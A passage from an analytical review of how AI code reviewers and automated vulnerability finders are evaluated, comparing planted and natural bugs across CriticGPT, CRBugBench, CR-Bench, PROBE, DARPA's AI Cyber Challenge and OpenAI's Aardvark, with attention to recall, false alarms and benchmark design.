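A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the bug in question, but also more likely to include a problem that doesn't exist. CriticGPT reported such nonexistent problems more often than people did, but less often than ChatGPT. The models that reported more of them also tended to catch more bugs.

McAleese and colleagues made the trade-off between catching bugs and making false claims adjustable. For each answer, the system writes 28 candidate critiques and scores each one with the model that predicts people's preferences. It then adds a bonus for every passage the critique covers and picks the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but contain more false claims. In signal detection terms, the bonus moves the criterion. At the standard setting, critiques cover four passages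 on average. The researchers say they don't know which balance is best for training.

In the human-AI teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors mainly checked CriticGPT's comments, often keeping them unchanged or removing them, and seldom added new ones. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented problems. The tests didn't include code with no serious bug, where the right response is to delete every comment, so it's unclear whether people would also check well in that case.

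### What the inserted bugs taught

The training carried over to natural errors, within limits. McAleese and colleagues compared the basic version of CriticGPT, without the search through candidates, with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training. On natural errors, CriticGPT caught more and made fewer false claims. Compared with the full ChatGPT, which had much more training, the basic CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs but could be less comprehensive on natural errors. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted ones.

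That loss resembles the result with planted letters. It also casts some doubt on the paper's estimate that making ChatGPT large enough to match CriticGPT would take about 30 times as much computing power in initial training. The researchers calculated this on inserted bugs, and CriticGPT's advantage on natural errors is probably smaller.

They also trained some critics only on critiques of unaltered answers. In an automatic evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of human graders, these critics did far worse than CriticGPT on both inserted bugs and natural errors. The drop on natural errors suggests that training on inserted bugs also helped CriticGPT find errors that nobody had planted.

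The likely reason is that planted bugs made the grading more reliable. Someone comparing two critiques of unaltered code has to work out whether an obscure claim is true and whether both critiques missed something important. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, but they agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug and could check which critique mentioned it. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisy rankings for unaltered code were a poor training signal for CriticGPT. Tampering also supplied most of the training data, so the critics trained without it may just have had less data to learn from. The paper doesn't separate the two effects.

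### The answers rated "flawless"

Both test sets contained only code with a known bug, so they could not show how often CriticGPT would report a serious problem in sound code. The paper's closest test to ordinary use was an audit of answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. The researchers ran the basic CriticGPT on many of them, and when it identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor said that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%.

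Each review with a critique was about four times as likely to end in a downgrade as one without. The figures don't show whether the critic led to more downgrades overall, because the 24% counts only answers that the critic had flagged, and the paper doesn't give the share it flagged. If the critic flagged half of all the answers, reviewers downgraded 12% of the total. If it flagged one in ten, they downgraded 2.4%, which is fewer than they would have by rating everything again. The two methods would produce the same number of downgrades if the critic flagged a quarter of the answers.

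Two quite different critics could have produced these figures:

- Perhaps 24% of the "flawless" answers had a serious problem, the critic flagged nearly everything, and raters without help noticed only a quarter of the problems. The critic's flags would then say almost nothing about which answers are bad, but its explanations would help people see what is wrong.
- Perhaps only 6% had a serious problem and the critic's flags were concentrated on those. A flag would then be about five times as likely on a bad answer as on a good one. That is a real signal, but a modest one. If one answer in a hundred were bad, only about 5% of the flags would be right.

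Reviewing some of the flagged answers without showing the critique would have helped separate the two possibilities. It would also have helped check for a third, that some reviewers believed an incorrect critique. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that invented bugs could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

The paper's appendix describes one test that included correct code. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was which without running either. Critiques from the model did not help significantly. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, and the researchers suspect that a single critique was too little effort to find the faults in the failing solutions. The critic was also an early version without the search through candidates. But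 this is the only experiment in which the critic had to help people tell sound code from faulty code, so the null result deserves more weight than its place in an appendix suggests.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

All the code in the CriticGPT tests was short. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer for whole pull requests, based on the company's Codex coding models. This reviewer can read the rest of the repository and run code. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, reports in a talk of the same title (2025) that the reviewer works much better with access to the repository than with the diff alone. It checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive.

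According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI favoured precision over recall so that developers would keep trusting the reviewer, and developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This evidence has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the evidence for CriticGPT. It gives some indication of how often the comments are worth acting on in ordinary work, although developers may change sound code to satisfy a reviewer. But nobody can tell from reactions and edits how many bugs the reviewer missed. Since the same Codex model also writes code, it may overlook the same things as author and reviewer.

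McAleese and colleagues had suggested that models, rather than people, could plant bugs, and other groups have worked on making planted bugs more realistic. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) trained a model to plant the kinds of mistakes people make, using 10,310 pairs of similar programs, one accepted and one rejected by an automatic judge. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real bug fixes in reverse. The model learns to restore the bug from the repaired file, so it must also choose a plausible place for it. Random planting puts bugs in implausible places, and locating bugs is where BugLab's detector lost most of its accuracy on natural ones.

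*BugPilot* (2025) uses accidental bugs instead of planted ones. An AI agent tries to add a feature to a program, and if it breaks something that used to work, the result is a new bug. These bugs trained repair agents more efficiently than deliberate ones did. They are natural in that nobody intended them, but they are an AI agent's mistakes, and existing tests catch all of them.

More realistic bugs seem to be harder as well. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, models had the lowest repair rate on the bugs that an AI judge had rated most realistic. Training on a mix of easy and hard planted bugs also helped a small model fix naturally occurring problems in other software, while training on only one kind made it perform worse than it did with no training. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that planted bugs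 are easier to produce than real ones but resemble the problems users report less closely, so recent projects mix the two, much as He and colleagues did for small classifiers.

In most of this newer work, the model is told that the code is broken and has to repair it. That is a considerable hint, so getting better at repair is only indirect evidence that a model will find a bug in code that nobody suspects.

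## AI reviewers tested on injected bugs and on bugs from project history

An agent that reviews pull requests at work is not told which ones contain bugs. CRBugBench, from Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, recreates this condition with 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private repositories at one large company, all of which introduced real bugs.

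In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge. In the other half, the bug escaped review, and the team traced it from a later fix to the pull request that had last changed the largest share of the repaired lines.

Each agent listed its findings with the most severe first. The table shows five of the ten models tested. A bug counts as caught if it appears among the agent's first five findings.

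| Model | Bugs caught by people before merge | Bugs that escaped | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 |

### Caught bugs, escaped bugs and unknown bugs

All ten models found a smaller share of the escaped bugs, by 15 to 23 percentage points. The likely reason is that reviewers tend to catch the easier bugs, which is also why CriticGPT's natural errors were easy. Some of the gap may also come from tracing errors, because the agent has no bug to find if a fix leads back to the wrong pull request.

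The pattern may plausibly continue in the same direction for bugs that nobody has found yet, but these data can't show whether the agents would find half of them or some other share. An escaped bug got into the benchmark because one person ran into it and described the faulty behaviour in an issue, and another person fixed it. Bugs that nobody has noticed may be harder to see in the code, or they may be obvious to a careful reader but not have caused trouble yet. In the second case, an agent could do better on them than on the escaped bugs.

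The same selection affects the comparison with people. Yang and colleagues report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. People score 50% because the benchmark includes equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers caught and missed. The combined 82.1% is the average of 100% on the bugs people caught and the agent's 64.2% on the bugs they missed. The team found similar numbers of both kinds while building the benchmark, but those numbers depend on how the team searched, as in the Chromium OS study. The percentages also exclude bugs that neither people nor agents ever found.

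They also found that people were worse than agents at catching severe bugs and better at catching maintainability problems. I would expect a pattern like this even if reviewers caught all kinds of problems equally well, because a trivial bug that escapes review rarely gets its own issue and fix.

### Better reviews or longer ones

Averaged over both kinds of bug, recall rose from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% for Opus 5, released in July. Opus 5 also wrote nearly three times as many findings. If only the first finding counts, recall rose from 36% to 42%.

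Many of the extra findings identified a real bug, which random claims would almost never do. But the number of findings that matched nothing on record also rose, from about 1.8 per review for Opus 4.6 to about 5.5 for Opus 5. The paper doesn't report how many of those were wrong, so it is impossible to tell how much of the progress comes from greater sensitivity and how much from a looser criterion for reporting bugs.

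The experiments with prompts suggest that the agents' criterion for reporting a finding affected recall. The standard prompt encouraged agents to report only important findings. When the team asked for a comprehensive list instead, recall within the first five findings rose by 5.8 percentage points for Opus 4.8, at about 10% higher cost, and by similar amounts for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Recall did not improve for Opus 5, which already wrote long reviews.

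Yang and colleagues say this prompt nudges agents to explore. But for the three models that improved, the amount of input text, a rough measure of how much they read, fell in five of six comparisons. Perhaps these agents had already noticed many of the bugs but left them out as too minor or too doubtful.

A longer list needn't waste much of a developer's time if the agent ranks it well. In 89% of the reviews that contained the known bug, the bug was among the first three findings.

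Spending much more on the search also raised recall. Pooling five independent reviews raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 4.7 points, at more than five times the cost. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, from the lowest setting to the highest increased its recall from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

### Which bugs the agents missed

The odds of an agent catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when a reader could see the bug in the diff as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a run of the program. Severe bugs were easier to catch, and usability bugs were harder. The odds were lower for larger changes and for changes that mixed several types of file. Repository size made no clear difference after adjusting for the size of the change, presumably because the agent can start from the diff.

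When the pull request was itself a bug fix, the agents' odds of catching a new bug in it were about half those for a new feature. In Chromium OS, by contrast, human reviewers were much more likely to catch a security defect when the change was a bug fix. The agents may concentrate on whether the fix works and neglect what else it breaks. The two studies cover different kinds of defect, so this difference between people and agents may not hold up, but if it does, it would help in dividing review work between them.

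Most misses were errors of judgement about files the agent had opened. Across the six strongest models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. Only about one miss in ten happened because the agent never opened the file. In the visual search experiment, observers had never looked at the target in over half of their misses. The comparison favours the agents, because opening a file is much easier than fixing on one shape among 24, and the diff usually names the file. Still, more reading alone would probably not prevent most of the agents' misses.

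In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and the agents assumed that it did. In another task, from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 judged the surrounding code against the faulty line.

Running the code is one way to avoid this, but agents did so in only 8% of their turns, though Opus 5 did so a little more often. It caught a bug in yt-dlp, a video downloader, by fetching about 25 archived web pages and running the relevant part of the program. That part worked on only two of the nine livestream pages Opus 5 tried.

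Recall fell by as much as 25.5% on the private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explains about a fifth of the drop. The private code may also require more specialised knowledge, and the private repositories average over 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects.

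The models may also have memorized some of the open-source fixes during training. The private code can't have been in their training data, so the lower score on it is arguably the better guide to performance on new code. However, that score comes from only two repositories at one company.

### Mutated templates and real pull requests

CRBugBench contains only natural bugs. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five models on both planted and natural bugs. They made 100 samples by planting bugs in eight short code templates, using 13 types of mutation, and added 50 real bug-fix pull requests from projects such as React and Flask. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. They conclude that tests with synthetic bugs can overstate a model's ability by up to twelve times.

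F1 combines detection and false alarms, which the paper doesn't report separately for each source. Both can be estimated, because F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the sum of findings and recorded bugs. The estimates assume one recorded bug per planted sample and about 235 in the 50 real pull requests, based on the paper's overall counts.

| Model | Source | Findings | Matched | Unmatched | Recall |
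|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 planted samples | 90 | 80 | 10 | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 real pull requests | 100 | 11 | 89 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 planted samples | 80 | 72 | 8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 real pull requests | 55 | 7 | 48 | 3% |

The matches add up to almost exactly the totals in the paper's main comparison, 92 for Haiku and 80 for Sonnet. But the breakdown by programming language gives Haiku only 61, and another table shows recall falling when the researchers pooled two models' findings, which shouldn't be possible. The figures are therefore approximate at best.

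The sharp drop in scores on real pull requests probably has more to do with the answer key than with the models. Kumar and colleagues treated every block of code that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, so a fix that touched five places would count as five bugs, even if four of the edits were tidying. The models also seem to have reviewed the fix itself, since the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If so, the new code no longer contained the bug, and a reviewer who correctly approved the change would have scored zero.

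Haiku 4.5 did much better on other real pull requests. In the same paper, it found 41% of the 136 problems that people had selected in 50 pull requests for the Martian Code Review Benchmark. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on MCR-Bench, where the answers are defects that reviewers raised over several rounds of review. The model could read the earlier discussion, and almost two-thirds of the defects concerned things like documentation, layout and missing tests. MCR-Bench also excludes pull requests that were found after the merge to have introduced a bug, and these make up the harder half of CRBugBench.

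| Test of Claude Haiku 4.5 | What counts as a hit | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mutated templates | The planted bug | about 80% |
| MCR-Bench | A defect that reviewers raised | 63% |
| CRBugBench, before merge | The bug that a reviewer caught | 43% |
| Martian benchmark | A problem that people selected | 41% |
| CRBugBench, escaped | The bug that somebody fixed later | 23% |
| Real bug-fix pull requests | A place that the fix changed | about 5% |

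The rows use different instructions and scoring, so small differences between them mean little. But one model's recall ranges from 5% to 80% depending on the test, and four of the five results on real pull requests are far above the lowest. It seems fairer to say that recall fell from about 80% on planted bugs to roughly 20–45% on natural ones than to say it collapsed almost completely.

Diff size and bug origin are almost the same variable in Kumar and colleagues' data, so it is hard to tell how much of that drop is due to origin, though they call size the dominant predictor. No planted sample was longer than 40 lines, and 48 of the 50 real ones were longer than 50. Haiku's F1 was 0.66 on diffs under 10 lines and 0.80 on those from 10 to 50, nearly all of them planted. It fell to 0.07 on diffs from 50 to 150 lines and 0.04 on longer ones, all of them real. Scores changed fairly little with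 size within each source, and the big drop came where the source changed.

CRBugBench gives a better estimate of the effect of size, because all its bugs are natural. The odds of catching a bug fell by about 40% when the change was one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale). An agent that caught 72% of bugs in changes of average size would catch about 60% in the larger ones. Size would have to vary enormously to produce the twelvefold gap by itself. None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of origin, which would require planting bugs in real pull requests and comparing them with natural bugs in pull requests of similar length.

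### How the designer sets the prevalence

Every task in CRBugBench and every sample in the study by Kumar and colleagues has a bug. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also included clean code in *Sphinx*, selecting 450 buggy cases and 50 clean ones for each of five programming languages. This fixes the prevalence of bugs at 90%.

At that prevalence, even a careless reviewer looks precise. If a reviewer caught 80% of buggy changes and wrongly reported half of the clean ones, 94% of its reports would be correct. If only 1% of changes had a bug, fewer than 2% of the same reviewer's reports would be correct.

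Zhang and colleagues also use "buggy" loosely. They had GPT-4o write its own version of a change that developers had already merged, then turned the differences between the two versions into a checklist of things a reviewer should mention. Some of those differences are presumably mistakes, but others may be equally good ways to write the same code.

The clean cases, where the right response is "No comment", make up 10% of the score, and coverage of the checklists makes up the rest. GPT-4o scored 29.4 out of 100, and 41.1 after training on similar examples. The clean cases are worth only 10 points, so they can't explain all of the 11.7-point gain, but they could account for most of it or none of it. The main results give only the combined score, so a developer can't tell from them whether the trained model leaves sound code alone, even though sound code is the usual case at work.

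### Comments that match no known bug

A reviewer's list usually contains several findings besides the one on record. The simplest way to score the extra findings is to count them all as mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) does this in a test with 150 planted errors, and acknowledges that a finding which correctly identifies an error already in the material counts as a false positive. Its matching program can also wrongly credit a finding that points to the right place but doesn't identify the planted error.

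Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried to score comments more fairly in *CR-Bench*, the first version of the benchmark with 584 Python defects. An AI judge labeled each comment a "bug hit" if it identified the known bug, a "valid suggestion" if it made some other good point, or "noise" if it was wrong, irrelevant or not worth acting on. They ran the test on 174 of the pull requests.

GPT-5.2, reading each diff once, found 27% of the known bugs. Only 3.6% of its comments identified known bugs, but 84% were useful if valid suggestions also counted. Those rates imply about 1,320 comments, or 7.6 per pull request, of which around 47 identified known bugs, 1,060 were valid suggestions and 220 were noise. A reviewer who found every known bug but wrote as many comments would still have a precision of only 13%, so the 3.6% figure mostly reflects how much the model wrote.

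The 84% is not much more informative. The judge's instructions included the description of the known bug, the names of the files in the fix, and the comment, but not the code. That is enough to decide whether a comment describes the known bug. But the judge could assess whether any other comment was correct only by how plausible it sounded, and AI models are good at writing plausible comments.

Later results from the same team suggest that the boundary between useful and useless comments is unstable. In the first version, asking GPT-5.2 to reread the change for missed bugs raised recall to 33% but lowered the share of useful comments to 66%. In the second, Pereira and colleagues used three judges and only two labels, and a similar second look raised both recall and the useful share for every model. The judges disagreed about how many comments were useful. Three experienced developers who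 labelled 60 comments also disagreed, with agreement between pairs ranging from 0.48 to 0.75.

A high share of useful comments is also a poor indicator of how many bugs a reviewer finds. The judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs.

Checking an unmatched finding against the code is the only way to know whether it is right. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that searched whole repositories instead of reviewing a change. The study used 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best agent found 20.8% of these bugs, and no agent's precision was above 8.1%.

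A panel of AI judges then checked 100 findings from each of nine models. The judges had the code and were told to produce a working demonstration of each bug. Excluding inconclusive cases, the panel confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no known bug. A person who graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it on 93% of the 131 that neither called inconclusive. The rate varied between models, and for three of them the panel confirmed only 64% to 73% of all findings. But on this evidence, it would be badly wrong to count every unmatched finding as a false alarm.

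It is less clear whether these bugs are worth a developer's time. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the valid ones unfixed for at least ten years. Some may be harmless, and others may matter to users who never reported them. A benchmark that scores against past fixes counts all of them as false positives, as it does invented bugs.

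The agents also found a different mix of bugs than the maintainers fixed. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a type of input the program should accept, made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the fixes. Even within a single type of bug, the findings of separate GPT-5.6 Luna runs overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Two runs of one model are therefore not independent enough to serve well as the separate reviewers that capture-recapture requires.

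This difference limits what we can infer about unknown bugs from recall on project history. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench, which are bugs that people eventually noticed and chose to fix. Its recall on all the bugs in the same pull requests could be higher or lower, since agents seem to be better at finding some kinds of bug that people rarely get round to fixing.

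## Planted and real vulnerabilities in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Benchmarks built from project history can only score defects that somebody has recorded. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, systems searched real open-source software in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities, and they also earned points for finding unknown, natural ones.

The entrants were autonomous programs that combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. Forty-two teams took part, and seven reached the final in summer 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by its organisers and members of three finalist teams, counts 48 scored tasks from 24 projects written in C or Java. The projects ranged from a photo library with 16,000 lines of code to Wireshark,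 a network analyser with 4.9 million.

### How the organisers planted vulnerabilities

Security experts wrote the planted vulnerabilities by hand, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the winning team's repair system. Most imitated old vulnerabilities without copying them, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. The set also included a few natural vulnerabilities that the organisers found while preparing the tasks or selected from unreported fuzzing results.

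The organisers also made inputs that trigger the vulnerabilities. This confirms that the flaws can be triggered, but not that they resemble developers' mistakes. *SoK* reports no test of whether they do.

In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, examined the six vulnerabilities planted in his project. Three were in code for invented network protocols, one called "totallyfineprotocl". Stenberg thought the flaws were fairly straightforward and suspected that many current tools would find them, though he hadn't looked closely at the other projects.

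Yet all seven finalists missed two of those six. To trigger them, a system had to build an input that would still work after several steps of encryption or scrambling. Stenberg was judging how easy the flaws are to see in the code, but the contest also required systems to trigger them.

Some of the planted flaws were artificial. Three, including one in curl, were backdoors labelled "flag", as in hacking competitions. A system could repair them by deleting the labelled code. Five of the 63 were the same error repeated within one large function of Shadowsocks, a proxy program.

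A system could also have cheated by comparing the contest's code with the public version of the project, since the differences would include the planted flaws. The rules banned this, along with techniques for recognising code the organisers had written.

### What counted as proof, and what a mistake cost

Every scored task came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds data into part of the project. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets somebody crash the program through a harness. To claim one, a system had to submit the input that caused the crash and specify the harness. The organisers' software then ran the harness on that input to check whether the crash happened reliably.

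Many memory errors don't crash a program by themselves, so the test versions included sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program when they detect an error. The planted vulnerabilities covered 34 types, including path traversal, in which an attacker makes a program open files it shouldn't.

A valid proof earned up to two points and a working repair up to six, and both values fell by as much as half as the deadline approached. The scoring system then multiplied a team's score on each task by

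1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were right. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost about 6%, and one that was right a fifth of the time lost 41%. Duplicate proofs earned no extra points but did not count as mistakes. Duplicate repairs did.

These rules favour a loose criterion, because a team that is wrong half the time still keeps 94% of its points. A maintainer who has to read every report would probably want a much harsher penalty. Even this mild penalty affected the ranking. Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals, lost 16.3 points to it and finished 8.7 points behind second place.

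### The results

The results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and from programme manager Carney's award-ceremony slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
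| Real vulnerabilities found | 1 | 18 |

Recall on planted vulnerabilities is accurate only if the planted vulnerabilities are counted correctly. DARPA originally announced that the final had 70, which made recall 77%. It later corrected the number to 63, which raised recall to 86% with no change in the number found.

The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems. Team Atlanta, the winner, had the most valid proofs, 43 after removing duplicates. Even if all 43 were for planted vulnerabilities, its own recall would be 68%.

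*SoK* attributes most of the difference in scores to stability, and some of the misses had little to do with a system's ability to find vulnerabilities. Two teams stopped making progress partway through, probably because the compiled files for one Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered.

The improvement since the semifinal is also hard to interpret. The teams had another year and newer language models, but the final also had different planted flaws, in 24 projects instead of five, and fewer restrictions on how the systems ran. The organisers had made many of the flaws in Wireshark, Shadowsocks and systemd (which manages services on Linux) easy to trigger, because they wanted to test how well the systems repaired flaws and handled duplicates.

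DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. According to Carney, this is the cost per success, which can be a proof of a vulnerability, a repair, a correct verdict on somebody else's report, or a correct grouping of related submissions. He puts total spending at $359,000, which would mean about 2,400 successes. But the figures in *SoK* add up to only around 430 correct submissions without duplicates, which would put the cost at more than $800 each. Duplicates may explain the gap, since one team submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability. The same runs also searched for planted vulnerabilities, so neither figure is the cost of finding an unknown one.

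### A recall for planted flaws and a count for real ones

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. They also found 18 real ones by DARPA's count, but nobody knows how many real vulnerabilities the projects contained, so the 18 could be most of them or one in a hundred. The count itself is uncertain, because *SoK* reports 25 real vulnerabilities, 12 of them repaired, and doesn't explain why DARPA's figure is lower.

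Mills's formula from the 1970s would give a total of 18 × 63 / 54 = 21 real vulnerabilities, leaving only three undiscovered in all those projects. But the formula assumes that real vulnerabilities were as easy to find as planted ones, which there is good reason to doubt.

*SoK* tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by running ordinary fuzzers, without AI, for up to six hours on each harness that could reach one. Over three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, though the choice of harnesses gave them a hint. But all the projects used the tools and harnesses of Google's OSS-Fuzz service. Where OSS-Fuzz had been running for years, it would probably have exposed natural flaws as easy as those 34 long before the contest. The finalists together found 22 (76%) of the 29 planted flaws that the fuzzers missed.

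Java code also accounted for a larger share of the real vulnerabilities found (12 of 18) than of the planted ones (23 of 63). One possible reason is that fuzzing works less well on Java, so years of fuzzing left more natural flaws behind there. The fuzzers found 4 of the 23 planted flaws in Java, compared with 30 of the 40 in C.

Different teams often found the same real vulnerabilities. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* lists six that the team found, four of which other teams also found. The teams used similar tools and the same harnesses, so they probably also missed many of the same vulnerabilities. The overlap is therefore only weak evidence that few were left.

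### What a working proof does to false alarms

Requiring a proof can greatly increase precision. If one item in a thousand is defective, the reviewer with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% is right in only 1.6% of its reports. Suppose it must produce a working proof and does so for 70% of its correct reports, while one in a thousand of its false reports also passes. Precision rises to 92%, but recall falls to 56%.

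In the contest, about 84% of the proofs were valid, not counting duplicates. The share ranged from 62% for Theori to 100% for Team Atlanta and for Lacrosse, which had only one proof. The organisers checked the proofs by rerunning them, so nobody had to judge whether an explanation sounded plausible, as the AI judge in *CR-Bench* had to. Rerunning a proof did not show whether an attacker could exploit the crash or whether a maintainer would care about it.

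Running the program shows much less about whether a repair is correct. *SoK* tested two AI repair tools on the planted vulnerabilities. Of the repairs that passed every automatic check, experts judged 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some of the wrong repairs only suppressed the crash, and others changed what the program does.

The proof requirement also excludes real defects. A system could not get credit for a flaw in code that no harness reaches, and Mongoose, a networking library with 364,000 lines in the contest version, had only one harness. A flaw that gave a wrong result without a crash would not count either. The unchecked holiday request in Braz and colleagues' experiment would probably not have counted, because the program pays out money without any sign of an error.

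Some systems also mishandled flaws that qualified. One planted vulnerability in systemd crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof up to 100 times, but some systems tested theirs once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof. Another flaw needed a particular sanitizer, and only one team handled it correctly. Several systems treated distinct vulnerabilities among the five similar errors in Shadowsocks as duplicates.

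A system may also recognise a flaw but fail to trigger it. The rules allowed repairs without a proof, and three teams designed their systems to attempt them. Three of the 11 repairs for real vulnerabilities came without a proof. Requiring a proof would have excluded those three repairs, but also some bad guesses.

The contest included a small test of how teams judged a reported vulnerability when they had no proof of it. The organisers sent out 13 reports, 8 valid and 5 invalid. Three teams relied mainly on proofs and accepted a report if it matched a crash their system had produced. This gave them no way to reject a report, since failing to trigger a flaw doesn't show that it isn't there. Team Atlanta also wrongly matched two invalid reports to crashes. Two teams relied on a language model's judgement and assessed 10 and 9 of the 13 reports correctly. Five invalid reports are too few to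 show much about false-alarm rates, but the rest of the contest provides even less evidence, because nobody could certify any of the projects as free of vulnerabilities.

### Searching a recent change or a whole codebase

In 32 of the 48 scored tasks, the systems had to examine a recent change, and in the other 16 they had to search a whole codebase. The recent-change tasks contained 30 planted vulnerabilities, and the whole-codebase tasks contained 33.

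Pointing the language models to a code change seems to have helped them. Of the 22 planted flaws that the finalists found and ordinary fuzzing missed, 15 were in recent changes. *SoK* credits the models' ability to read the altered lines and work out an input that reaches them. Two teams also used directed fuzzing, an older technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but it found no flaws in these tasks that the other teams missed.

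The size of the advantage is less certain. All nine planted flaws in Shadowsocks and systemd were in whole-codebase tasks, and ordinary fuzzing could find most of them, so those tasks had fewer flaws that only the models could find. One task for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, also contained six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer triggered one of the hangs, it kept triggering the same one and couldn't reach the flaws behind it.

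Changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. Changes without any, which the organisers included only as places to look for real vulnerabilities, ran from 3,200 lines to over a million. A system could therefore have guessed from length alone whether a change contained a planted flaw, although there is no evidence that any did. The difference in length also makes results for planted and real vulnerabilities harder to compare, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' study, because the systems had far more code to read in changes without planted flaws.

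In these tasks, teams earned points for a vulnerability only if the change had introduced it or made it reachable. Two-thirds of the scored tasks therefore gave teams little reason to look for vulnerabilities already exposed in the older code.

### Aardvark and Codex Security

OpenAI has also reported a recall and a count for Aardvark, an AI agent it announced in October 2025. Aardvark studies a whole repository, checks new commits and searches the project's history. According to *Aardvark*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum, the agent tries to reproduce each suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment before reporting it.

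OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports a recall of 92% on "golden" repositories, which contained known and planted vulnerabilities. The figure combines the two kinds, so recall on natural vulnerabilities could be much lower. If Aardvark found all the planted vulnerabilities, its recall on the natural ones would be 84% if half of the total were planted, and 20% if nine in ten were.

For real software, there is again only a count. Techzine's *OpenAI Aardvark automatically detects vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI had found and disclosed dozens of vulnerabilities in open-source projects, ten of which had received a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The count is evidence that Aardvark can find previously unrecorded flaws, but it doesn't show what share of them it finds.

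Techzine also quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2% of commits introduce a bug. At that rate, for half of its reports to be correct, a reviewer that caught 92% of the faulty commits could wrongly flag only about 1.1% of the sound ones. Aardvark's high recall on golden repositories doesn't show whether it meets that standard.

In March 2026, OpenAI renamed the system Codex Security and released it more widely as a research preview. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* puts more emphasis on false alarms. It says that most AI security tools report trivial problems and false positives that security teams must sort through, and that automated validation gives Codex Security "higher-confidence findings". OpenAI is describing its own product, as it was with the 92% figure, so these claims are weaker evidence than the contest results, where the organisers reran every team's proofs.

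## How much a hint helps an AI system find a vulnerability

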